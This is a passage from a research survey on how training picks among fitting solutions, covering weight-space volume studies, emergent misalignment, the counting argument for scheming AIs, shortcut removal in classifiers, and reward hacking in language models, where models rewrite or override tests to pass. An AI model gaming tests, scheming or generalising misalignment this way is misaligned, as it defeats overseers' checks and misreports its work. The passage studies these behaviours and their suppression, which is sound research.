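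Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images in ten classes. They used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the settings. Each time the walk lands on a combination of accuracies, the algorithm lowers the chance of returning to it. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the total reduction for each combination shows how common it is.

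The table compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of perfectly fitting network with the accuracy that gradient descent reached on the same architecture.

| Dataset | Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
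| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but partly because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether the architecture becomes the main reason for generalization as the data grow therefore depends on the dataset and on how we measure the advantage.

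Theory offers a reason why randomly drawn networks that fit the training data do as well as they do. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers data that a small network of width w and depth d can explain. A larger network of width W and depth D can contain a copy of the small one in a huge number of ways, and these copies take up a lot of its weight space. If we draw a large network at random from those that fit n examples, its error rate on new examples is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A bound based on the large network's total number of weights would be about W²D/n. For w = 10, d = 3 and W = 1,000, the first bound is 3% of the second.

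That guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. If two rules agree on examples from that source, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find the intended one. The same reasoning suggests that a proxy would take up more of weight space than the intended rule if a smaller network could compute the proxy.

Mingard and colleagues compared how likely training and random sampling are to produce particular functions, instead of comparing average accuracies. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each small network and counted two copies as the same function if they labeled every test example alike. They estimated the probabilities for random sampling with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, and both favored simple functions with few errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude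 that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the training method makes smaller adjustments.

Mingard and colleagues' result may be compatible with Peleg and Hein's. Mingard and colleagues could compare a function's probability under training with its probability under random sampling only if the function turned up in training. With at most a million training runs, the training probabilities they could measure cover about six orders of magnitude. If training made some functions a few times more likely than random sampling does, the two sets of probabilities could still correlate well over that range while average accuracy changed noticeably.

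### Where volume fails to predict training

For larger networks, researchers can only measure the region around a network they have already trained. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the trained weights in random directions and record how far they can go before the outputs change noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the chance that random starting weights would land in that region. Most random directions miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so Scherlis and Belrose use statistics from the optimizer to sample those directions more often.

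For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was one in 10^360,000,000. A number like this is useful only for comparison. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers, one of which they had trained to fit the training data but do badly on a held-out set of images. By the end of training, the region around this classifier was smaller than the region around the other, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had been larger for much of training.

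The estimate covers only one region of weight space and leaves out how training moves through that space, so it is not the probability that training will produce such a network. Other regions may contain networks that compute the same function, for example with their hidden units in a different order. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample low-loss networks strictly in proportion to their volume, partly because SGD settles faster in directions where the loss is steep. They find it more plausible that volume predicts which broad region training ends up in.

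Volume can also favor the wrong solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that when the dataset is small, training finds solutions that take up the most volume but generalize poorly. Solutions that generalize better can take up less volume.

These volume studies measured either accuracy on examples from the training source, where the intended strategy and a proxy may be equally accurate, or the size of the region around one network. None directly measured how much of the fitting region each strategy occupies.

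### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

A language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area, such as bad medical advice, often starts to behave badly in unrelated areas too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is surprising because a narrower solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, would also seem to fit the examples. Researchers were able to build this narrower solution, but training does not normally find it.

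Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other areas did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model became generally misaligned if at least a sixth of the data was bad advice, and below that it learned neither the narrow nor the general behavior well.

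They did get a narrow model by penalizing any change in the model's outputs on non-medical questions. It gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. They then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a fixed vector added to the activity of one layer, a smaller adjustment to that layer's weights, and a larger one.

- **Efficiency** is how low a loss a solution reaches on the medical examples for a given size of change to the model. Turner and colleagues scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
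- **Stability** is how well a solution withstands disturbance. They replaced the learned adjustment x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x, and increased ε. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.

They also removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training it on the medical examples. The model became generally misaligned, so ordinary training did not preserve the narrow solution.

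The general solution had the lower loss even with each solution at its best size, so the two did not fit equally well. This differs from the five-feature example, and whether the narrow solution counts as near-optimal depends on how much extra loss is allowed. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must decide whether each question is medical, and that its occasional mistakes add heavily to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.99 on 95% of questions and 0.01 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.24. A general model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.85 has a lower average loss, 0.16, although it is less confident on most questions. Nobody had tested this explanation when the researcher proposed it.

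Later work supports the preference for a general solution but raises doubts about how to measure it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one harmful dataset. None produced a model with better general alignment and a similar or lower training loss. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions, as we would expect if the datasets lead to a shared general solution.

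However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect more fragile than earlier papers suggested. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, though this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that the standard test gives quite different results with longer prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad generalization is still contested. Turner and colleagues' comparison shows which solution training tends to find in their setup, but not why the model can represent general misalignment so efficiently.

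### The counting argument about AI goals

Some researchers use the number of fitting models to argue that advanced AI systems will probably end up with unintended goals. Joe Carlsmith (2023) sets out a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs*. It concerns schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training.
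2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, because performing well in training would help it pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that performing well in training would serve the model's later goals. The fourth step also needs a link between the number of possible models of a given kind and the chance that training produces one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways a model could be a schemer are a reason to take scheming seriously unless something about training makes it unlikely.

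Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always overfit. A network that generalizes has to label new examples in a specific way, whereas one that overfits can label them in almost any way. For 1,000 new images with two possible labels each, fewer than one in 10^161 of the possible labelings are at least 90% correct, yet trained networks often reach that accuracy. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to count functions as if they were all equally likely.

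The objection defeats the fourth step as it stands. The evidence on simplicity bias and volume also supports the objection, since it shows that training and random sampling both strongly favor some functions over others. The number of possible goals is therefore very weak evidence about which one a model will have.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that they would weight each possible outcome by how strongly the network and its training favor it, and that they never meant to count every function equally. They expect unintended outcomes to have most of the total weight. This version of the argument does not predict overfitting, because functions that memorize the data have little weight. In the earlier numerical example, weighting made the million arbitrary rules almost irrelevant, but the network still copied color 91% of the time.

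A network can also avoid overfitting without learning the intended strategy. One that copies color generalizes perfectly to new examples from the training source, so success on ordinary test data does not show that training favors the intended rule over a proxy. Training favored the proxy in Shah and colleagues' networks and Puli and colleagues' classifier, even though the intended feature was available and more accurate.

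Critics answer that the weighted argument could also predict failures that don't happen. Language models follow instructions in languages that were largely absent from their instruction training, although many other rules would have fit the same data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels largely fixed this, even though many strange rules would still have fit.

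These examples show that the intended rule can have a large weight, especially once the data rule out an obvious proxy. They don't show that it has the largest weight for the goals of an advanced system, where designers may not know which proxies to rule out. The defenders have a coherent argument but no measurement of the weights it depends on. Counting long-term goals can't show whether scheming is likely, because that depends on how easily training reaches scheming compared with other ways of getting high reward.

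Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more relevant measurement, the share of random starting weights that lead to a given behavior after training. Mingard and colleagues estimated something close to this by retraining small classifiers thousands of times. Doing the same for goals would require a training run that produces recognizable goals, a way to tell them apart when they lead to the same behavior in training, and enough runs to compare how often each appears.

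## Removing one shortcut from a classifier that has several

Designers who find that a classifier relies on a shortcut usually change the data or the loss to suppress it, hoping that the classifier will use the core feature instead. But a classifier with several shortcuts available might switch to another shortcut. Researchers can test this directly in image classifiers by assembling images from parts, choosing how well each part predicts the label, and measuring accuracy on images where a particular part is misleading.

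### Cars, backgrounds and watermarks

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars for this purpose. Each image shows a car in the center, a background scene and another object on the right. The task is to decide from the car's body whether it is an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two shortcuts match independently, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the images.

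Every combination is equally common in the test images, so Li and colleagues first weight them like the training data to calculate a classifier's overall accuracy. They then subtract this from its accuracy on images where only the background misleads, where only the object misleads, and where both do. The table shows these differences in percentage points.

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
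|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

GroupDRO gives extra weight during training to whichever group of images has the highest loss. To form the groups, it needs labels for the background or object in each image. With only background labels, it shrank the background gap but more than doubled the object gap. With only object labels, it shrank the object gap but widened the background gap. Three other methods that use such labels showed the same pattern, which Li and colleagues compare to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

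JTT (Just Train Twice) does not need these labels for its training images. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. Its mistakes were therefore mostly on images with a misleading background, and the second model improved on those. After two passes, the predictions matched the background and the object about equally often, at roughly 71%. Compared with ordinary training, JTT then reduced the object gap but worsened the background gap.

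Accuracy on the images where both shortcuts mislead improved in every row of the table, including all eight runs in which a method had labels for only one shortcut. The gap on those images narrowed from about 69 points to between 25 and 65. General-purpose training tricks did not reliably narrow the gap. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image onto another, widened it to 86.5 points.

The study also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters but none of those in the validation set do. Li and colleagues created a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. On ImageNet-W, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

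They then retrained the network's final layer on images with altered textures. This reduced its reliance on texture, but the watermark now raised carton accuracy by 36 points, compared with 30 for an ordinary retrained layer. The six-point difference is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so it amounts to three images. The overall loss of accuracy from the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The UrbanCars effects are far larger and much harder to attribute to chance.

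### Adding and subtracting features

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a theory of when removing one shortcut makes matters worse. In its simplest form, a linear classifier sees one core feature and several shortcuts. Each feature points to the correct label with a fixed probability p, independently of the others once the label is known. The salience of a feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

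s = log( p / (1 − p) )

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of 0. With unlimited training data, logistic regression adds the saliences of the features that point to one label and subtracts those that point to the other. If the core points the right way, the classifier is therefore correct whenever

core + shortcuts that help − shortcuts that mislead > 0

To remove a shortcut, a designer randomizes it in every training image without changing the label, for example by pasting each car onto a randomly chosen background. The shortcut then matches the label half the time, so its salience drops to 0. The other saliences do not change.

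Suppose the core is right 90% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 80%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table shows the total for inputs where the core is right, and a negative total means the classifier gets the input wrong.

| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing removed | B removed | A removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.59 | 2.20 |
| Only A | 0.65 | −0.74 | 3.59 | 2.20 |
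| Only B | 3.75 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| A and B | −2.13 | −0.74 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

At first, the classifier gets an input right when only A misleads, because the core and B together narrowly outweigh A. Removing B lowers the total from 0.65 to −0.74, so the classifier gets that input wrong. Removing A instead makes the total positive in every row, because the core outweighs B.

Without B, the classifier follows A whenever A and the core disagree, so removing B turns it into an exact copy of A. Removing A turns it into an exact copy of the core. On new examples from the original source, the classifier that uses all three features is right 96.7% of the time, the copy of A 95% and the copy of the core 90%. This is the same conflict as in the skin-lesion example, and a tolerance of two percentage points would exclude the intended strategy. Suppression can still produce the intended strategy because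 it changes the data, and therefore which models are near-optimal.

Alavi proves several general results for this setting:

- **The worst case never gets worse.** It occurs when every remaining shortcut misleads, and its total is the core's salience minus all of theirs. Each removal raises that total, so worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of inputs where the classifier does worst, cannot fall.
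- **Particular groups can get worse.** Removing a shortcut that was helping a group lowers the group's total by that shortcut's salience. The group goes from right to wrong if its total was positive but no larger than that salience.
- **Complete removal is unnecessary.** Every group is right once the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. Removing the most salient shortcuts first gets there with the fewest removals.

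These results explain why the gaps for single shortcuts in UrbanCars could widen while accuracy improved on the images where both shortcuts misled. In the worked example, A's weight never changes, and A does more damage after B's removal only because less evidence opposes it. The wider gaps in UrbanCars therefore may not reflect greater reliance on the other shortcut, as Li and colleagues describe them.

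The same additive rule also holds when every feature always predicts the correct label in training and the classifier converges to the maximum-margin solution described earlier. A feature's salience is then the square of its size, and removing one feature does increase each remaining feature's share of the total weight.

### Four and eight shortcuts in cats and dogs

Alavi tested the theory on deep networks trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Each photograph also carried four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a color tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained five networks for every possible choice of shortcuts to remove and tested them on every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

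With no shortcuts removed, the networks were 99.2% accurate on ordinary test images and 0% accurate on the worst group. The animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%, so each shortcut was far more salient than the core. The theory implies that one remaining shortcut would then be enough to make accuracy on the worst group very low. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one shortcut removed, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four.

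The theory also predicted well which groups would gain accuracy and which would lose it. Each of the 512 cases combined a set of shortcuts already removed, one further shortcut to remove and a test group. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the cases, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the newly removed shortcut had been helping and another shortcut still misled the classifier.

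Once the designer had removed every shortcut that misleads in a group, removing another that helps lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, and by 24.5 points when it was the last of the four to be removed. The predicted change was zero, on the assumption that the core was always right in these groups. But the networks often could not tell the cats from the dogs, and had relied on the helpful shortcut to classify them correctly.

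A further experiment used eight shortcuts and removed only four of them. On test images where one or more of the untouched shortcuts misled and all the other shortcuts were helpful, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of these images and improved in none. In the four groups without a significant drop, only one of the untouched shortcuts misled and the other three were helpful. Learning to ignore four shortcuts had not taught the networks to ignore shortcuts in general. Ordinary test accuracy barely reflected this problem, falling only from 99.9% to 99.2%.

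A shortcut can do more damage without the network giving it more weight, but networks sometimes start using a shortcut they had ignored. In one of the five runs with four shortcuts, changing the striped pattern moved the original network's score by only 0.08 on average, so a list of that network's shortcuts would have missed the stripes. After Alavi removed the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, the same change moved the score by 2.97.

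### Birds with backgrounds and watermarks

For a more realistic test, Alavi pasted photographs of landbirds and waterbirds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of the images. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing removed | Background removed | Watermark removed |
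|---|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark | 97.3% | 93.5% | not reported here |
| Only the background | 91.9% | not reported here | 86.2% |
| Both | 66.5% | 93.4% | 85.8% |

The table leaves out the groups in which only the removed shortcut misleads, since that shortcut should no longer have much influence. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark misled, and removing the watermark shortcut lowered it by 5.7 points on images where only the background did. Each removal also greatly improved worst-group accuracy, and removing both raised it to 98.2%. The side effects were much smaller than with the cats and dogs because the pretrained network could recognize the birds well.

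Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%. Removing both the background and the object raised it to 94.1%, while accuracy weighted to match the training data fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%. JTT again narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap, so the effect Li and colleagues found does not depend on their particular images.

### Edits that change the core by mistake

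Designers increasingly use generative models to edit training images, and a second model, the validator, to check that each edit has not changed the core feature. If an edit turns a waterbird into a landbird and the validator accepts it, the image keeps the label "waterbird", and training on it teaches the classifier that the bird's appearance is an unreliable guide to the label.

In the worked example, the core starts out right 90% of the time. With A removed, the classifier gets every group right as long as the core looks more reliable than B, which is right 80% of the time. If 12.5% of the edits reverse the core, its apparent reliability falls to 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80, the same as B's. With both shortcuts removed, the classifier could still get every group right if almost half of the edits reversed the core, because it would have no shortcut to use instead.

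One bad edit can be enough when the training data contain no other exceptions. Suppose the bird and the watermark are both always right in training, and each contributes its weight to the score for the correct label. Every image then has a margin of w_bird + w_mark. After one bad edit to the bird, that image has a margin of w_mark − w_bird. Any weight on the bird now lowers the smallest margin, so the maximum-margin classifier gives the bird no weight and relies entirely on the watermark. (The full proof also requires a suitable correctly edited image, so that the classifier can't use the removed shortcuts to explain the bad one.)

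In a simulation of this setting, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A sufficiently strong penalty on large weights prevented this. A single genuine training image whose watermark indicates the wrong class also prevents it, because the classifier must then use the bird to classify that image correctly. Most real datasets contain such exceptions, and the deep networks did not collapse after one bad edit. But when only the background was removed from the bird photographs, a 5% rate of bad edits still cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

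The theory was less accurate about how many bad edits a deep network can tolerate. For the cats and dogs with every shortcut removed, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, with no sharp threshold, from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% when 30% were bad. For the birds, Alavi predicted thresholds of 10% with the background removed and 50% with both shortcuts removed, but performance broke down much earlier. Correcting for the small share of waterbirds (21%) lowered the predicted thresholds to 3% and 21%, which fit the results well, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure.

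Validators can make many such mistakes. In another experiment, Alavi trained a network to generate edits that would change the classifier's answer, and used a general-purpose image model as the validator. The validator accepted 79% of the edits that altered a cat or dog and 92% of those that altered a bird. Some of the accepted edits painted over almost the whole image.

Alavi therefore recommends auditing a sample of accepted edits, and derives a certificate that uses the audit. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, it states that

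error on edited data ≤ e + c / (1 − d)

Here e is the classifier's error rate on ordinary data, c is the share of accepted edits that change its prediction, and d is an upper estimate of the share of accepted edits that altered the core. For example, if e is 2%, c is 3% and d is 10%, the bound is about 5.3%. The bound held in every deep-network test, but it was loose. For the birds it was about 8–9%, and the measured error was under 2%.

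The certificate depends on the validator not selectively rejecting valid edits that change the classifier's answer. It covers only images with a single edit, of a kind the designer thought to try, so it gives no guarantee when two shortcuts mislead at once, which was the worst case in all of these experiments.

### Side effects of removing or penalizing features

Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the shortcut does not predict the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can happen in a balanced dataset, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the spurious feature. Khani and Liang attribute the effect to the inductive bias of models with more parameters than training examples, and derive it exactly for linear regression without noise.

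A small example shows how an unnecessary feature can affect what such a model learns. Suppose the correct answer is twice feature 1 plus feature 2, and feature 3 is irrelevant. The only training example has the value 1 for all three features, so its answer is 3. Many sets of weights fit this example. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest norm, which gives each feature a weight of 1.

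If we add a fourth feature that always copies feature 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.75 each, so feature 1 effectively counts for 1.5, closer to its true value of 2. Removing the copy doubles the error on an input that contains only feature 1, from 0.5 to 1, but eliminates an error of 0.25 on an input that contains only feature 2. Although the copy added no information, removing it changed which fitting model the training found, so the error fell on some inputs and rose on others.

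Khani and Liang also find that removing one spurious feature can make a model more susceptible to others. Their experiments on face photographs and toxic comments indicate that the results carry over to non-linear models. Their proposed remedy, robust self-training, removed spurious features without reducing overall accuracy.

Designers who don't know which features are shortcuts may penalize every feature they don't already trust. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested this approach in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, using models whose features included known causes of the outcome, causes the designer didn't know about, and a shortcut. The penalties applied mainly to the weights on the unknown causes and the shortcut, since a designer could not tell these apart.

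In linear models, the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with the known causes, because the model could get the same information from features that weren't penalized. The standard penalties failed when the shortcut correlated with the unknown causes, and could even increase the model's dependence on it.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unknown causes, and the shortcut tracks that sum in training. If all three features vary by the same amount, a weight of 1.41 on the shortcut can replace a weight of 1 on each cause. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, is therefore smallest when the model uses only the shortcut, because the sum is then 1.41 instead of 2. An L2 penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when half of the prediction comes through the shortcut. If there were no penalty and the shortcut contained a little noise, the best fit would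 give the shortcut no weight.

An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, as this example shows. Hong and colleagues argue that it never can, but in their own simulations the model's dependence on the shortcut rose under L2.

One method did succeed against a shortcut that correlated with unknown causes. It penalizes a feature more heavily the smaller its estimated effect on the outcome. But in the simulations, Hong and colleagues set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, which comes close to specifying which feature to drop. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known causes.

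### Whether the core or another shortcut takes over

The strength of the core relative to the remaining shortcuts combined seems to matter most. A designer who removes some shortcuts at random may leave the strongest in place. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *MiMu* after finding that image classifiers depended more on backgrounds than on watermarks. They infer that removing a weak shortcut could increase reliance on a strong one. The number of shortcuts also matters, because several that are each too weak to outweigh the core can outweigh it together.

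A classifier also loses less accuracy in switching to the core when the core is strong. Removing every shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 98.9% to 98.5% for the birds, but from 99.2% to 73.0% for the cats and dogs. Both classifiers had switched to the core, but a developer who judged them by ordinary accuracy might well reject the one for cats and dogs.

The network must also have learned to represent the core, or have the chance to learn it. Alavi tested this by retraining only the final layer on the edited images. Worst-group accuracy reached 95.7% for the birds, because the pretrained network already contained the information needed to classify them. For the cats and dogs it reached only 19.0%. Those networks had been trained from scratch on images with easy shortcuts and had never learned to represent the animals well, so their other layers needed retraining too.

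A partly removed shortcut can keep much of its influence. When Alavi edited only about half of the cat and dog images at a time, worst-group accuracy with all four shortcuts covered was 40.3%, compared with 70.9% when every image was edited. The theory's predictions about losses also became less reliable. In simulations with half-edited data, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the partly removed shortcuts were still helping the classifier.

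Edits by generative models often had a similar weakness. They rarely damaged the bird or car, but only 14–43% of accepted edits changed the type of background. Worst-group accuracy on the rebuilt UrbanCars averaged 72.0% with these edits and 94.1% with exact ones.

All of this assumes that the designer can find the shortcuts, but some search methods fail when there are many. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images, changing any one of them altered at most 1.3% of predictions, because the other seven were usually enough to keep the prediction the same. A search based on changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in the classifier's score found all eight in every run. But a search can test only the features that a person or program proposes, and the training data alone isn't enough to determine which of them is the core feature.

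Alavi also tried to generate proposals automatically by having language models compare examples that were hard for a classifier with examples it got right confidently. This method identified the background in the bird photographs and both shortcuts in UrbanCars. It did not work for the sentence-implication task that McCoy and colleagues studied, where it proposed differences in style and sentence complexity but never the word-overlap shortcut that HANS was designed to expose. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, and the method looked mainly for properties of individual sentences.

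## Suppressing unwanted strategies in language models

In the image experiments, researchers could list the shortcuts because they had put them there. In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a reward for the text or code it writes, and nobody can list in advance every way to earn that reward. Some are reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

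In a common form of this training, the model makes a group of G attempts at each task, and a program or another model gives each attempt a reward r. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts at a coding task solve it, 1 rewrites the tests so that they always pass, and 13 fail. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.19, and each of the three passing attempts has an advantage of 0.81, its reward minus that average. Training therefore reinforces the hack as strongly as each real solution. Suppressing the hack requires changing the reward, the training data or what the model is able to do.

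### Puzzles with editable tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task in which hacking can be measured exactly. The model has to reach a target by using each of the given numbers once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. One file holds the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both files, and its reward depends on whether the test passes, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, such as 15, or make the test accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues separately check whether the answer solves the original puzzle, which they call the true reward. They count an attempt as a hack if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

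Of eight models trained directly on this task, only two learned to hack, and the rest got better at the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues also trained models first on about 15,600 answers written by a stronger model, keeping every answer that passed the test. About 1.2% of these answers, fewer than 200, were hacks. After this extra step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, finished reinforcement learning with a hacking rate of 96%, almost always by overriding the test. A smaller model that had learned to hack without these examples always changed the target instead.

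Khalifa and colleagues then tried several ways to suppress hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was a penalty p, which reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p. At the values they used, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a hack still received more reward than a failed attempt.

The penalty can work anyway because an attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group average. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts solve the puzzle, 10 are hacks and 4 fail. With p = 0.75, a hack gets a reward of 0.25 and the average is 0.28, so training discourages hacking. With p = 0.25, a hack gets 0.75 and the average is 0.59, so training still reinforces hacking, though less than real solutions. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. If a group contains no real solutions, however, no penalty below 1 gives the hacks a negative advantage.

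Every method brought hacking below 20%, but the effects on real performance were very different.

| Suppression | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|
| Penalty on hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
| Prompt forbidding changes to the tests | Settled near 40% |
| Stricter version of that prompt | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Removing hacks from the examples beforehand | Reached about 78%, the highest |

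With the stricter prompt, at least 80% of attempts must have been neither hacks nor solutions. Suppression can therefore leave a model with no working strategy, and researchers can easily miss this if they report only the hacking rate.

The recovery under the penalty is strong evidence that the intended strategy took over, because any new kind of hack would have shown up in the true reward. The penalty also covered every kind of hack that the task allowed, which in the additive theory of shortcuts is like removing all the shortcuts at once. Applying the penalty did not require checking each answer independently, because every hack changed a file in a way that a program could detect.

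In other coding tasks, a program can hack the tests without changing any files, for example by returning the expected answers to tests the model has seen. Khalifa and colleagues looked for such hacks on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that they had not used in training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hacking rate was 38% for the model trained without a penalty and 15% for the model trained with the largest penalty. The penalty therefore reduced a different kind of hacking on a different task, but the rate was still above the original model's 3%.

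Filtering the examples beforehand kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Each example must be checked reliably, but only once. Another experiment supports the idea that the examples caused the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples and varied only the share that were hacks. The models began hacking later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

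### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both described in 2025, the training prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, which in the puzzle experiment was exploiting the loophole. Researchers remove the instruction after training, hoping that the model has learned to hack when told to rather than as a general habit.

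This could work because training changes the weights less when the model already produces the behavior it is learning to imitate. Suppose a model is being trained on examples of hacks, which it produces 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. In cross-entropy training, the gradient from an example is roughly proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to it. That is 0.99 without the instruction but only 0.10 with it, so the weights change much less with the instruction. This resembles gradient starvation, where the instruction is the easy feature and the general habit of hacking is the feature the model fails to learn.

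In reinforcement learning, the same effect may also hinder the model from learning to solve the task. If the instruction leads to 15 hacks and one real solution in a group of 16, all 16 attempts receive the full reward, so every advantage is zero. Training then encourages neither hacking nor solving the puzzle. This could explain why real performance recovered only partly in the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, even though hacking almost disappeared once they removed the instruction.

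Inoculation prompting can also serve the narrower purpose of keeping one bad behavior from leading to others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that models that learned to hack in the company's coding environments went on to behave badly in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Inoculation prompting was one of three measures that worked against this spread. With it, a model can learn the narrow solution of hacking without misbehaving elsewhere, instead of the general one that ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce.

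The designers must know the behavior well enough to describe it, which limits the method when strategies are open-ended. The model may also still hack if a later prompt asks it to, because training rewarded it for doing so.

### Hacking that fades and returns

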